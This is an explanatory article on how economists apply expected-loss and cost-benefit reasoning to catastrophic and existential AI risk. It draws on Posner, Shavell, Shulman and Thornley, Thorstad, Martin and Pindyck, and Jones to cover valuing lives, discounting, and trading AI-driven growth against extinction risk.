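# Catastrophic AI Risk in Economics: Expected-Loss Arguments for Precautionary Regulation

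## What is the expected-loss argument for regulating AI?

Economists and policy analysts use the expected-loss argument to make the case for regulating artificial intelligence before it causes a disaster. They argue that even a modest chance of an accident that ends civilisation amounts to an enormous loss on average, so a government can justify heavy spending or strict restrictions to reduce that chance. The arithmetic is old, and regulators already use it for airbags. People disagree about whether it still gives sensible answers when the accident would end civilisation.

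Expected loss is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner supposes that a tsunami strikes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people. The expected loss is then 2,500 deaths a year, which should be compared with the annual cost of protection. Posner thought sirens and public education were well worth buying by that test, but moving people away from the coast mostly was not.

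For AI, the argument in its simplest form has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation.
2. The probability of this is more than negligible.
3. The loss would be enormous.
4. Some available measure would lower the probability.

If all four hold, the measure is worth taking whenever it costs less than the drop in probability multiplied by the loss.

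Public versions of the argument tend to be shorter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on extinction and other catastrophes: "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable". Bengio mentions the catastrophe, its probability and the loss, but not the regulatory measure or its cost. If he meant the remark literally, his rule also differs from the economists' rule, because he sets a maximum acceptable probability, while an economist would ask how much it costs to reduce the probability.

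Bengio was talking about disasters of very different sizes. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, with or without human extinction. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A war that killed billions would be catastrophic, but if the survivors eventually rebuilt, it would not be existential. The threshold for "catastrophic" varies. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, and laws set their own numerical thresholds.

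### The economics of accidents

The underlying model comes from the economics of accident law, which asks how careful people should be when their carelessness might hurt others. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out in a few lines. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if the accident happens. Each extra dollar of care lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it did. Society wants to make the following total as small as possible:

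x + p(x)L

The total cost is the amount spent on care, x, plus the expected loss, p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of a loss of size L. Spending more on care is worthwhile as long as the next dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. Spending should stop at the level x* where the last dollar reduces it by exactly one dollar, which is where −p′(x*)L = 1.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 3% chance of an accident that would do $100 million of damage. Its expected loss is $3 million. A $1 million safety measure would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $1 million. The plant should buy it, because it saves $2 million. Another $1 million measure would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. The plant should not buy that one, because it saves only $500,000. Together the two measures cost $2 million and save $2.5 million, so someone who compared only the totals would wrongly buy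 both.

Judge Learned Hand proposed a similar rule in 1947, before economists made this argument. Under his rule, an injurer who skips a precaution would be liable if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One* that Hand left it unclear whether he meant total or marginal amounts. The difference can be huge for very large losses. If no amount of spending would lower the probability of a loss, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the loss.

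The plant will not take the right amount of care unprompted if an accident would harm its neighbours, because the plant pays for the care while the neighbours bear the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. One remedy is to make the plant pay for the harm afterwards. Shavell shows that an injurer who must cover the full loss from every accident will choose the level of care that is best for society. The other remedy is for the state to prescribe the level of care in advance.

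Governments decide what to require using cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected costs and benefits in a common unit, usually money. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of the American airbag requirement, which costs about $6 billion a year and saves about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million a life. US agencies count each life saved at about $10 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. The benefit is therefore around $50 billion a year, far more than the cost.

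### When the loss is a civilisation

The formula can be applied to a loss (L) of any size, but several conditions that make it a good guide for chemical plants and airbags are missing when the loss is total.

Cars crash every day, so regulators can count the lives that airbags save. Shulman and Thornley concede that no catastrophe of the size they study has ever happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from a long-run frequency. They rely instead on near misses, statistical models and trends in technology. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, thinks this lack of experience also affects people's instincts, because humanity learned to handle epidemics, wars and dangerous animals by trial and error, which works only if someone survives the errors.

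Society also cannot recover from an accident that kills everyone, which affects the case for using expected loss. A country with thousands of chemical plants, each with its own small risk, will lose close to the expected loss each year and can budget for it. When Shavell adds insurance to his model, he justifies using expected values on the same grounds, that accidents are independent and the population is large. An accident that kills everyone can happen only once, so society loses either nothing or everything, never the average. I don't think this makes expected loss meaningless, since governments often make one-off decisions based on the odds, but using it here needs more justification than using it for airbags.

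Liability also fails in a catastrophe, because the threat of damages keeps a firm careful only if someone will be around to sue and the firm will be around to pay. This seems to be the best reason for acting beforehand, and it holds even for someone who distrusts every estimate of L. Precautionary regulation means rules that restrict or slow an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm. Airbag requirements do not qualify, since people were already dying in crashes. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious possible harm justifies action even when its probability is unknown. The legal scholar Sunstein describes protection against harm that nobody can yet establish as central to this principle. The expected-loss argument is more demanding, because it needs a probability to multiply by the loss.

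The size of L creates another problem. Posner once priced human extinction at $600 trillion. At that price, the chemical plant's $1 million measure would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 600 million, a change too small for anyone to detect. The answer then depends almost entirely on the loss and the drop in probability, the two numbers people know least about, and hardly at all on the measure's cost. Barrett (2017) reports that published values for preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, partly because authors define the catastrophe differently. Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that its conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off, but the same is true of the case for almost any proposal that comes with some account of how it might help.

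The argument need not rely on extinction alone, because expected loss is a sum over all outcomes. Parson points out that for some risks the largest part of that sum may come from mid-sized disasters, which are less severe but much more likely. If AI is one of those risks, a regulator could justify considerable precaution without assigning a monetary value to extinction.

### From asteroids to AI

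In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner applied the accident model to extreme cases: asteroid strikes, a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* gives his rule of thumb that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability.

Posner also used the rule in reverse. He divided what society spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the annual probability at which that spending would make sense. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. For an asteroid big enough to kill everyone, he put the loss at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future people who would never live, at $50,000 each. The resulting probability is roughly one in 150 million, which is not far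 from actual estimates of the risk, so spending looked about right. For a two-kilometre asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million a life and got a loss of $3 quadrillion. Current spending would then make sense if the annual chance were about one in 800 million, but the actual estimate was about one in 250,000.

The smaller disaster comes out five times worse than extinction because Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold for very improbable deaths. Parson finds the grounds for this cut wholly unpersuasive, but undoing it only strengthens the case for spending more. His more serious complaint is that the method compares totals and ignores what any particular measure would achieve. He agrees with Posner that society should do more about these risks, but thinks the calculation gives no guidance on how much more to do or which measures to take.

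Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even if extinction is very unlikely, because it preserves the value of all future human lives. The worked example was again asteroids. Posner had considered superintelligent machines but set them aside as decades away.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites both authors and applies the reasoning to AI. Charles Jones is a Stanford growth economist who has since gone on leave to work at the AI company Anthropic, as Platypus Economics discloses. His main calculation counts only the danger to people now alive. Shulman and Thornley do the same for a political reason. They argue that a government that gave full weight to all possible future people would demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens for minuscule reductions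 in risk, and that the citizens would not accept this. Leaving out future generations makes the modern argument easier to accept than Matheny's, since a reader can reject every claim about them and still find the expected loss very large.

### Money, rules and stopping

People who accept the argument often disagree about what it supports, and Bengio's own views show the range of possible responses. His remark about a 1% chance sounds like a reason to stop building advanced AI, but in the same article he calls for independent third parties to examine the companies' safety methods. He has also launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to develop safer AI. A person can consistently support stopping development, requiring oversight and funding safety work, but each position needs different evidence.

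The easiest claim to defend is that reducing the risk is worth spending money on. It requires a risk, a loss and spending that would help. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to invest in making it safer. The amount depends on the risk, the value of the lives at stake and the effectiveness of the spending, and it is zero when the risk is low and the spending achieves little. Deciding how much to spend still leaves open how to spend it. Barrett, for example, asks how to divide money between reducing the risk directly and researching what would reduce it.

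A government can fund safety research without restricting anyone, but to justify a rule it has to show that developers would not take the precaution anyway, that the rule would make them take it, and that the full cost, including any delay to useful products, is smaller than the expected loss the rule removes. Jones supports the first point. He sees "huge externalities" in what the AI labs do and thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, though he leaves the choice of policy open and only raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. He does not show that any particular rule would work. A large L makes reducing the risk valuable, but it is not evidence that a licensing scheme would reduce it. Some costs are also extremely hard to price. When Posner reached bioterrorism, where the proposals involved police powers and limits on research,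 he dropped his calculation and argued from intuition about liberty and security.

Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, such as how fast they drive from whether they drive at all. Whether to stop an activity is the second kind of question. The chemical plant in the earlier example still costs society $2 million after buying its one sensible safety measure, half in care and half in remaining expected loss. It should stay open if it produces benefits worth $5 million, but if it produces only $1.5 million, society would be better off without it, even though the plant is as careful as it should be. A rule about care alone would not close it, because the owner pays $1 million for care and collects $1.5 million. The case for stopping an activity therefore requires an estimate of all its benefits.

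Posner's accelerator example shows how sensitive such an estimate can be to the assumed probability of disaster. Some physicists had considered a remote possibility that collisions at Brookhaven National Laboratory would set off a chain reaction and crush the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. The only evident way to reduce that risk was to close or sharply restrict the research. Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million before counting the danger. He assumed a one in 10 million chance of disaster each year, which gave an expected loss of about $500 million over ten years of operation. On these figures, the project had a net cost of $100 million and should not go ahead. Parson instead used an upper bound from the European laboratory CERN, one in 500 million a year, which reduced the expected loss to $10 million and made the collider worth building. He doubted that such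 calculations would ever decide a case like this, and thought the decision would depend on how people weigh prudence against the pursuit of knowledge.

AI's possible benefits are far larger than a collider's and at least as hard to estimate. Jones considered them in a separate 2024 paper, where he asked how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. For his 2025 figures, he assumed that AI gets built, so the figures support spending on safety. Using them to argue for a moratorium would also require weighing AI's benefits against the risk of extinction.

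## How can the loss of a civilisation be given a value?

To value a catastrophe, economists usually start with what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so economists put the value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group at $10 million. The figure comes from what each person would pay for a slightly better chance of survival, not from a price anyone put on a life.

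Researchers estimate these amounts by surveying people or observing their behaviour. Shulman and Thornley explain that US agencies rely mainly on studies of how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

For a small risk, the formula is:

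VSL = (U_alive − U_dead) / U′

The numerator is the wellbeing a person would lose by dying. U′ is the extra wellbeing they would get from one more dollar, so dividing by it converts the loss into dollars. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) derive a fuller version and report that estimates typically fall between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, averaging about 7.

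### From one life to 8 billion

If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the total is $80 quadrillion. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would then be valued at $8 trillion.

The $8 trillion is more reasonable than it looks, because it comes to $1,000 a person for removing a one in 10,000 chance of death, which is the trade the VSL came from. An average American might well pay that, but someone who lives on $1,000 a year could not. The VSL rises with income, because richer people have more to lose by dying and each dollar matters less to them. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of comments on Jones's paper, cites estimates that it rises by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income. If so, a person with a tenth of an average American's income has a VSL of roughly $1 million to $3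 million, and the world total must be well below $80 quadrillion. An analyst can still use $10 million for everyone on the moral ground that all lives count equally, but the result no longer measures what people would pay.

The calculation also fails when the cut in risk is large. At the same price per unit of risk, an American would have to pay $2 million for a cut of 20 percentage points, but Martin and Pindyck put an average American's lifetime consumption at only about $1.6 million. They warn that the VSL holds only for small changes in risk and does not measure what a person would pay to escape certain death. Applying it to a whole country can easily give a total that exceeds the present value of everything the country will produce over the next 40 years. They also cite Hugonnier and colleagues, who used data on the health spending of about 8,000 people to estimate a VSL of about $8.4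 million, but found that people would pay only about $447,000 to avoid certain death, a figure they call the value of life at gunpoint.

People's budgets limit what they can pay to escape a danger, but not what they could demand for accepting one. If an AI company had to buy everyone's consent to a 20% chance of death, many people would presumably refuse any sum. For tiny risks the two amounts should in theory be close, so economists can often ignore the difference. For large risks they have to decide whether people should pay for safety or developers should pay for exposing them to danger, and they cannot settle that with the value of a statistical life (VSL).

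Martin and Pindyck avoid impossible totals by measuring losses as shares of consumption. The fall in consumption that would be as bad as dying depends on the coefficient of risk aversion (γ), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of 7 times lifetime consumption and a γ of 2, death is as bad as losing 88% of one's consumption. A disaster that killed a random 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza, would be as bad as a 26% fall in everybody's consumption. With a γ of 4, the same disaster would be as bad as a 21% fall.

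### Extinction, collapse and lasting loss of freedom

Simple VSL arithmetic values the loss from a war that killed everyone at $80 quadrillion, only slightly more than the $79.2 quadrillion loss from a war that killed 99% of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the first war would be many times worse. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, opens by retelling Parfit's example. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild over several centuries, but extinction would end every nation, family and shared project and prevent all future lives. Lashkari raises a similar doubt about Jones's approach when he asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals.

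Public opinion on whether extinction is uniquely bad seems to depend heavily on how the question is asked. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

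Someone who cares only about people now alive also has a reason to think extinction worse than the sum of the individual deaths. In Martin and Pindyck's version of the formula, U_dead includes the benefit that children and other heirs get from the dead person's money. Extinction leaves no heirs, so each death is a greater loss than the same death in a car crash. VSL studies cannot measure how much greater, because their subjects expected other people to survive them.

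Weitzman's *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007) models catastrophic climate change using a single number for the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of losing civilisation or the natural world. Weitzman calls this number "presumably very big" and assumes it rather than adding up the values of individual lives. This avoids the mistake of multiplying a small-risk price by 8 billion, but the answer depends on a value that nobody has measured.

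Collapse without extinction fits more easily into the share-of-consumption method. An economist can convert the deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption and add the consumption that the impoverished survivors lose. A lasting loss of freedom is harder to convert in this way. Lashkari lists the concentration of economic and political power, mass unemployment and the loss of the fulfilment people get from work as possible existential catastrophes that do not end in death.

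Analysts could ask people what share of their consumption they would give up to avoid living under a permanent dictatorship. If they say half and γ is 2, they should be willing to pay about 1% of their consumption to remove a 1% chance of such a dictatorship, compared with about 6.5% to remove a 1% chance of death. The answer of half is only an assumption, and people who have always been free may be poor judges of how much they would give up. But a permanent dictatorship would also harm later generations who will exist, so analysts can count their losses without deciding whether it is bad for people never to be born.

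### Counting future people

Valuing the loss from extinction requires deciding whether to count future people. The usual case for counting them is that there could be enormously many of them, that their lives will be good on average, and that a future with more good lives is better than one with fewer. Many people reject the last claim on the grounds that someone who is never born misses nothing. Those who accept it still have to choose a discount rate, which sets how much less weight benefits and losses get for each year they lie in the future.

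The choice of discount rate can matter more than the number of future people. At a rate of 7%, saving a life valued at $10 million 200 years from now is worth about $13 today. At 3% it is worth about $27,000, and at 1% about $1.4 million. If every future year of civilisation is equally valuable before discounting, then at 3% the whole future is worth only about 33 such years, even if it lasts for a billion.

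Economists often derive the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, which Weitzman gives in a version with uncertainty:

discount rate = δ + γg − ½γ²s²

Here δ (delta) is pure impatience, or how much less people value a benefit simply because it comes later. The second term multiplies γ by the growth rate of consumption, g, because an extra dollar will do people less good if they are richer in future. The last term lowers the rate when growth is uncertain, because a guaranteed benefit is worth more to people who might turn out poor. The usual size of the swings in growth is s. With δ and g both at 2%, γ at 2 and no uncertainty, the rate is 6%. Setting δ to zero lowers it to 4%. Swings of 2% would lower the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, though Weitzman argues that uncertainty about s itself can outweigh everything else in the formula.

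The growth term is a reason to discount money that does not carry over neatly to lives. A person born in 2200 may gain less from an extra dollar than people do now, but that does not make their life worth less. If anything, the VSL will have risen with income, by 1% to 2% a year given 2% growth and the estimates Lashkari cites. An analyst who discounts at 3% but lets the VSL grow at that rate is discounting lives at only 1% to 2%, which makes a very large difference over two centuries.

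The remaining factor is impatience, measured by δ. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that economists who study growth and financial markets usually put δ between 2% and 5%, while others, such as Nicholas Stern, argue that on ethical grounds it should be zero. Martin and Pindyck regard δ as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value. If future people's lives are discounted at zero, only the chance that those people never live keeps the total from growing without end.

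### Why high risk can make safety less valuable

Thorstad bases his objection on that chance. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that expected value is the right guide. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, starting from a simple model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord.

Let each century of human life have the same value, v, and let each century carry the same chance of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this one, then a chance of (1 − r) of getting v for the next, and so on:

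v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Surviving this century is therefore worth v/r. With a risk of 20% per century, that is only five centuries' worth of value. Now suppose that some policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of survival goes up by fr, so the gain is:

fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk was. Halving the risk gains half of v, the value of one century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing it completely gains only v. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove now, but it also means that humanity will probably not last as long afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

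If a policy instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less the higher the risk is. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

Thorstad then makes the model more generous by assuming that later centuries are worth more than this one. The table gives the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk (say from 20% to 18%) on that assumption. Under linear growth the tenth century is worth 10 times as much as the first, and under quadratic growth 100 times.

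| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | about 5,000,000v |

Reducing the risk of catastrophe comes out as astronomically valuable only for people who think the risk is low. Assuming that a policy cuts the risk by the same fraction in every future century doesn't change this much. If the risk is 20% per century and every century has the same value v, a 10% cut gains five-ninths of v, and a 90% cut gains 45v.

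Safety is still important. A century of life for billions of people is immensely valuable, and a policy that secured a tenth of that value would be worth almost any price. The result mainly weakens arguments that multiply a tiny cut in risk by trillions of future lives. In Thorstad's example, a cut of one trillionth gains one trillionth of a century's value, which may do less good than lifting a few people out of poverty.

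The main reply is that the risk may be high now and fall sharply later. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth about 10,000v, and the same 10% cut in risk gains 200v instead of 0.1v. But the gain falls to about 27v if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to about 3v if it lasts twenty, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

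Thorstad agrees that this is the best way to rescue the astronomical claim, but he thinks the evidence for such a fall is weak. A commenter on an online version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objects that even a risk of 0.01% per century is too pessimistic, since it would make survival for ten billion years practically impossible. The commenter says that engineers routinely make failures far rarer than that, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. But aircraft engineers learned from crashes, and extinction rules out the trial and error that Bostrom described.

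A critic of Thorstad makes a related point in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last another 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate, and 10,000 years at a tenth of that rate, 0.01%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%. A fixed cut in this year's risk is then worth about five and a half times as much as on Stern's figure alone.

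### Leaving future people out

Shulman and Thornley's main calculation does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it counts only American lives over one decade. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population below 9 billion, so each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in it. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average.

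At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

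The weak point is the estimated reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, but AI is a small part of the package. Of the roughly $320 billion they list, about $300 billion goes on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by preventing outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19, so the package could pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

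The method shows how much a policy must reduce the risk to justify its cost. Under the cautious assumptions, $10 billion of safety research breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by about one in 65,000. A regulation that slowed the whole industry and cost the country $1 trillion in lost or delayed products would have to lower it by about one in 650, a reduction 100 times as large.

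Shulman and Thornley also describe the sacrifices a government might demand if it gave overwhelming weight to future people. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never come out. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts. They expect these sacrifices to add little to what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund, because each safety measure reduces the benefit of the others. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of spreading and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first chance, and early detection halves the second. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

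Shulman and Thornley's analysis can still include future people by counting what present people would pay to protect them. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Defenders of future generations will object that this gives future people only as much weight as present voters want to give them, but Shulman and Thornley chose the approach so that voters would accept it.

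### More than one catastrophe

All of these calculations consider one danger, or one package of measures, at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that this can give the wrong answer when the measures are expensive. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. With a γ of 2, society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent just one of them. It would give up only 60% to prevent both, because people who have already sacrificed 40% feel any further loss much more.

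Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since its benefit of 40% exceeds its cost. But once society has paid for one, the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, less than its cost, so society should prevent only one of the two catastrophes.

Starting with the worst danger does not always help. In another of their examples, preventing one catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of consumption, while preventing each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the largest. Preventing all three would be better than that, but the best plan is to prevent only the two smaller ones.

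Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They do not include AI, and they stress that the numbers are rough. With a γ of 2, the amounts society would pay to remove each danger separately add up to about 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to remove all seven together. It should prevent all of them except climate change and earthquakes. With a γ of 4, it should prevent all of them except bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

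The ordinary test still works for small projects, as long as there are not too many of them. A $10 billion research programme barely changes what Americans can consume, so the government can judge it more or less in isolation. But before spending several per cent of national income on AI safety, as some of Jones's calculations support, a government would have to compare it with what the same money could do about pandemics and nuclear war.

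Other dangers can also raise the value of preventing a given catastrophe if they would leave people poorer, because each further loss would then hurt more. In the two-catastrophe example, society would pay 40% to prevent one catastrophe when the other is also a threat, but only 33% if the other did not exist. A danger that would kill everyone lowers the value instead, as in Thorstad's model, because there may be nobody left to benefit.

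## How much risk of extinction would AI's benefits justify?

Stopping AI would also mean giving up benefits that could include much higher incomes and cures for most diseases. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction those benefits would justify. His answers run from zero to more than 90%. They depend less on how fast AI makes the economy grow than on how much people value extra money and whether AI also helps them live longer.

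Jones took leave from Stanford to join Anthropic, as Stanford's economic policy institute reported in *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. He wrote both this paper, published in a journal in 2024, and his 2025 paper on safety spending before the move.

### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines an AI that society can run for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Here δ is a hazard rate, not the impatience in Ramsey's formula. To keep the arithmetic simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. After T years of use, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

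Should society run the AI for one more year? Doing so puts the whole value of being alive, u(c), at risk with probability δ. In return, consumption grows by g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to people's wellbeing, where u′(c) is what one more dollar adds. Dividing both amounts by c × u′(c) leaves a cost of δ × v(c) and a benefit of g, where

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

This v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep going while the cost is below the benefit, and stop when

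v(c) = g/δ

In the United States, a VSL of $10 million spread over 40 remaining years makes each year worth $250,000. Annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. Like the VSL, v rises as people get richer. The rule doesn't depend on population size or the discount rate, since they scale the cost and the benefit equally.

Jones sets g at 10%, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and tries two purely illustrative hazards. At a hazard of 2% a year, g/δ is 5, below the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so society should never switch the AI on. At 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10. How long that takes depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion.

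With a γ of 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises slowly, reaching 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. (American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.) Getting there takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, the value reaches 10 once consumption is up by 57%, so society should stop after 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk. With a γ of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, having run a 2% risk.

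Under this rule, a safer technology can lead people to take more risk in total. If the hazard is halved to 0.5%, people with log utility would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction, because each year of growth carries half the risk. With a γ of 2, the effect is small, and the total risk never goes much above 5%, whatever the hazard.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

A γ of 2 makes people so cautious because it caps wellbeing. If today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's utility function with a γ of 2 is 7 − 1/c. Death is worth 0, life today is worth 6, and no amount of consumption can raise utility above 7. An infinitely rich life is only one-sixth better than an ordinary American one, so anyone with those preferences should refuse to risk today's life for infinite riches if the chance of dying is above one in seven.

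The real limit is lower still, because people would get richer even without AI. In a second model, Jones has society decide once whether to adopt AI permanently, at a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest one-time risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
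|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a γ of 2, going from very fast growth to infinite consumption justifies only about two extra percentage points of extinction risk. With log utility (γ = 1), infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that economists often assume a γ above 1 anyway.

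The ceiling may rise, though. "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (Houlden, 2024) relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it would have 1,000 years ago, because there are better medicines and other products to spend it on. If AI invented enough new things to raise the ceiling from 7 to 12, an immediate jump to it would justify up to a 50% risk of extinction, ignoring the growth that would have happened anyway. Nobody knows how to measure the ceiling, so the cautious result depends on a number that economists infer from how people value ordinary amounts of money.

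Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than extra money does. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy rises to 200 years, and the acceptable risk with a γ of 2 and 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. Most of that increase follows from the discount rate. Jones effectively discounts the future at 2% a year, half of it for the chance of dying. At that rate, an endless stream of equally good years is worth 50 of them. Halving the death rate lowers the effective rate to 1.5% and raises the stream's value to about 67 years, so society could accept a 25% chance of losing everything and still break even. As Jones puts it, extra years of life are "in the same units" as the extinction risk, while the value of extra money has an upper limit.

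Even if AI cut the death rate only from 1% to 0.9%, raising life expectancy from 100 to 111 years, the acceptable risk in the same model would be almost 10%, twice the limit for growth alone. Using Jones's paper to argue for or against a moratorium therefore requires a forecast of what AI will do for medicine. The paper gives no such forecast and only assumes that the death rate would halve.

Jones also tried giving much more weight to the future. With infinite consumption, a γ of 2 and no change in lifespans, this lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. The 91% depends heavily on population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate constant and fewer deaths then make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler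 example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

### Growth without AI, and the option of waiting

These limits come from comparing adopting AI with never having it. A limit of 29% does not mean society should accept a 29% risk if a few years of research could bring it down to 5%. Jones agrees that delay may be optimal, and says his calculations apply once the risk cannot be lowered further.

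One of Houlden's two extensions to the first of Jones's models lets consumption grow at 2% a year while the AI is off. Jones assumed no growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. In one setting, this change shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15, and in another it leads a society that would have used the AI not to start. In most of the others it makes little difference.

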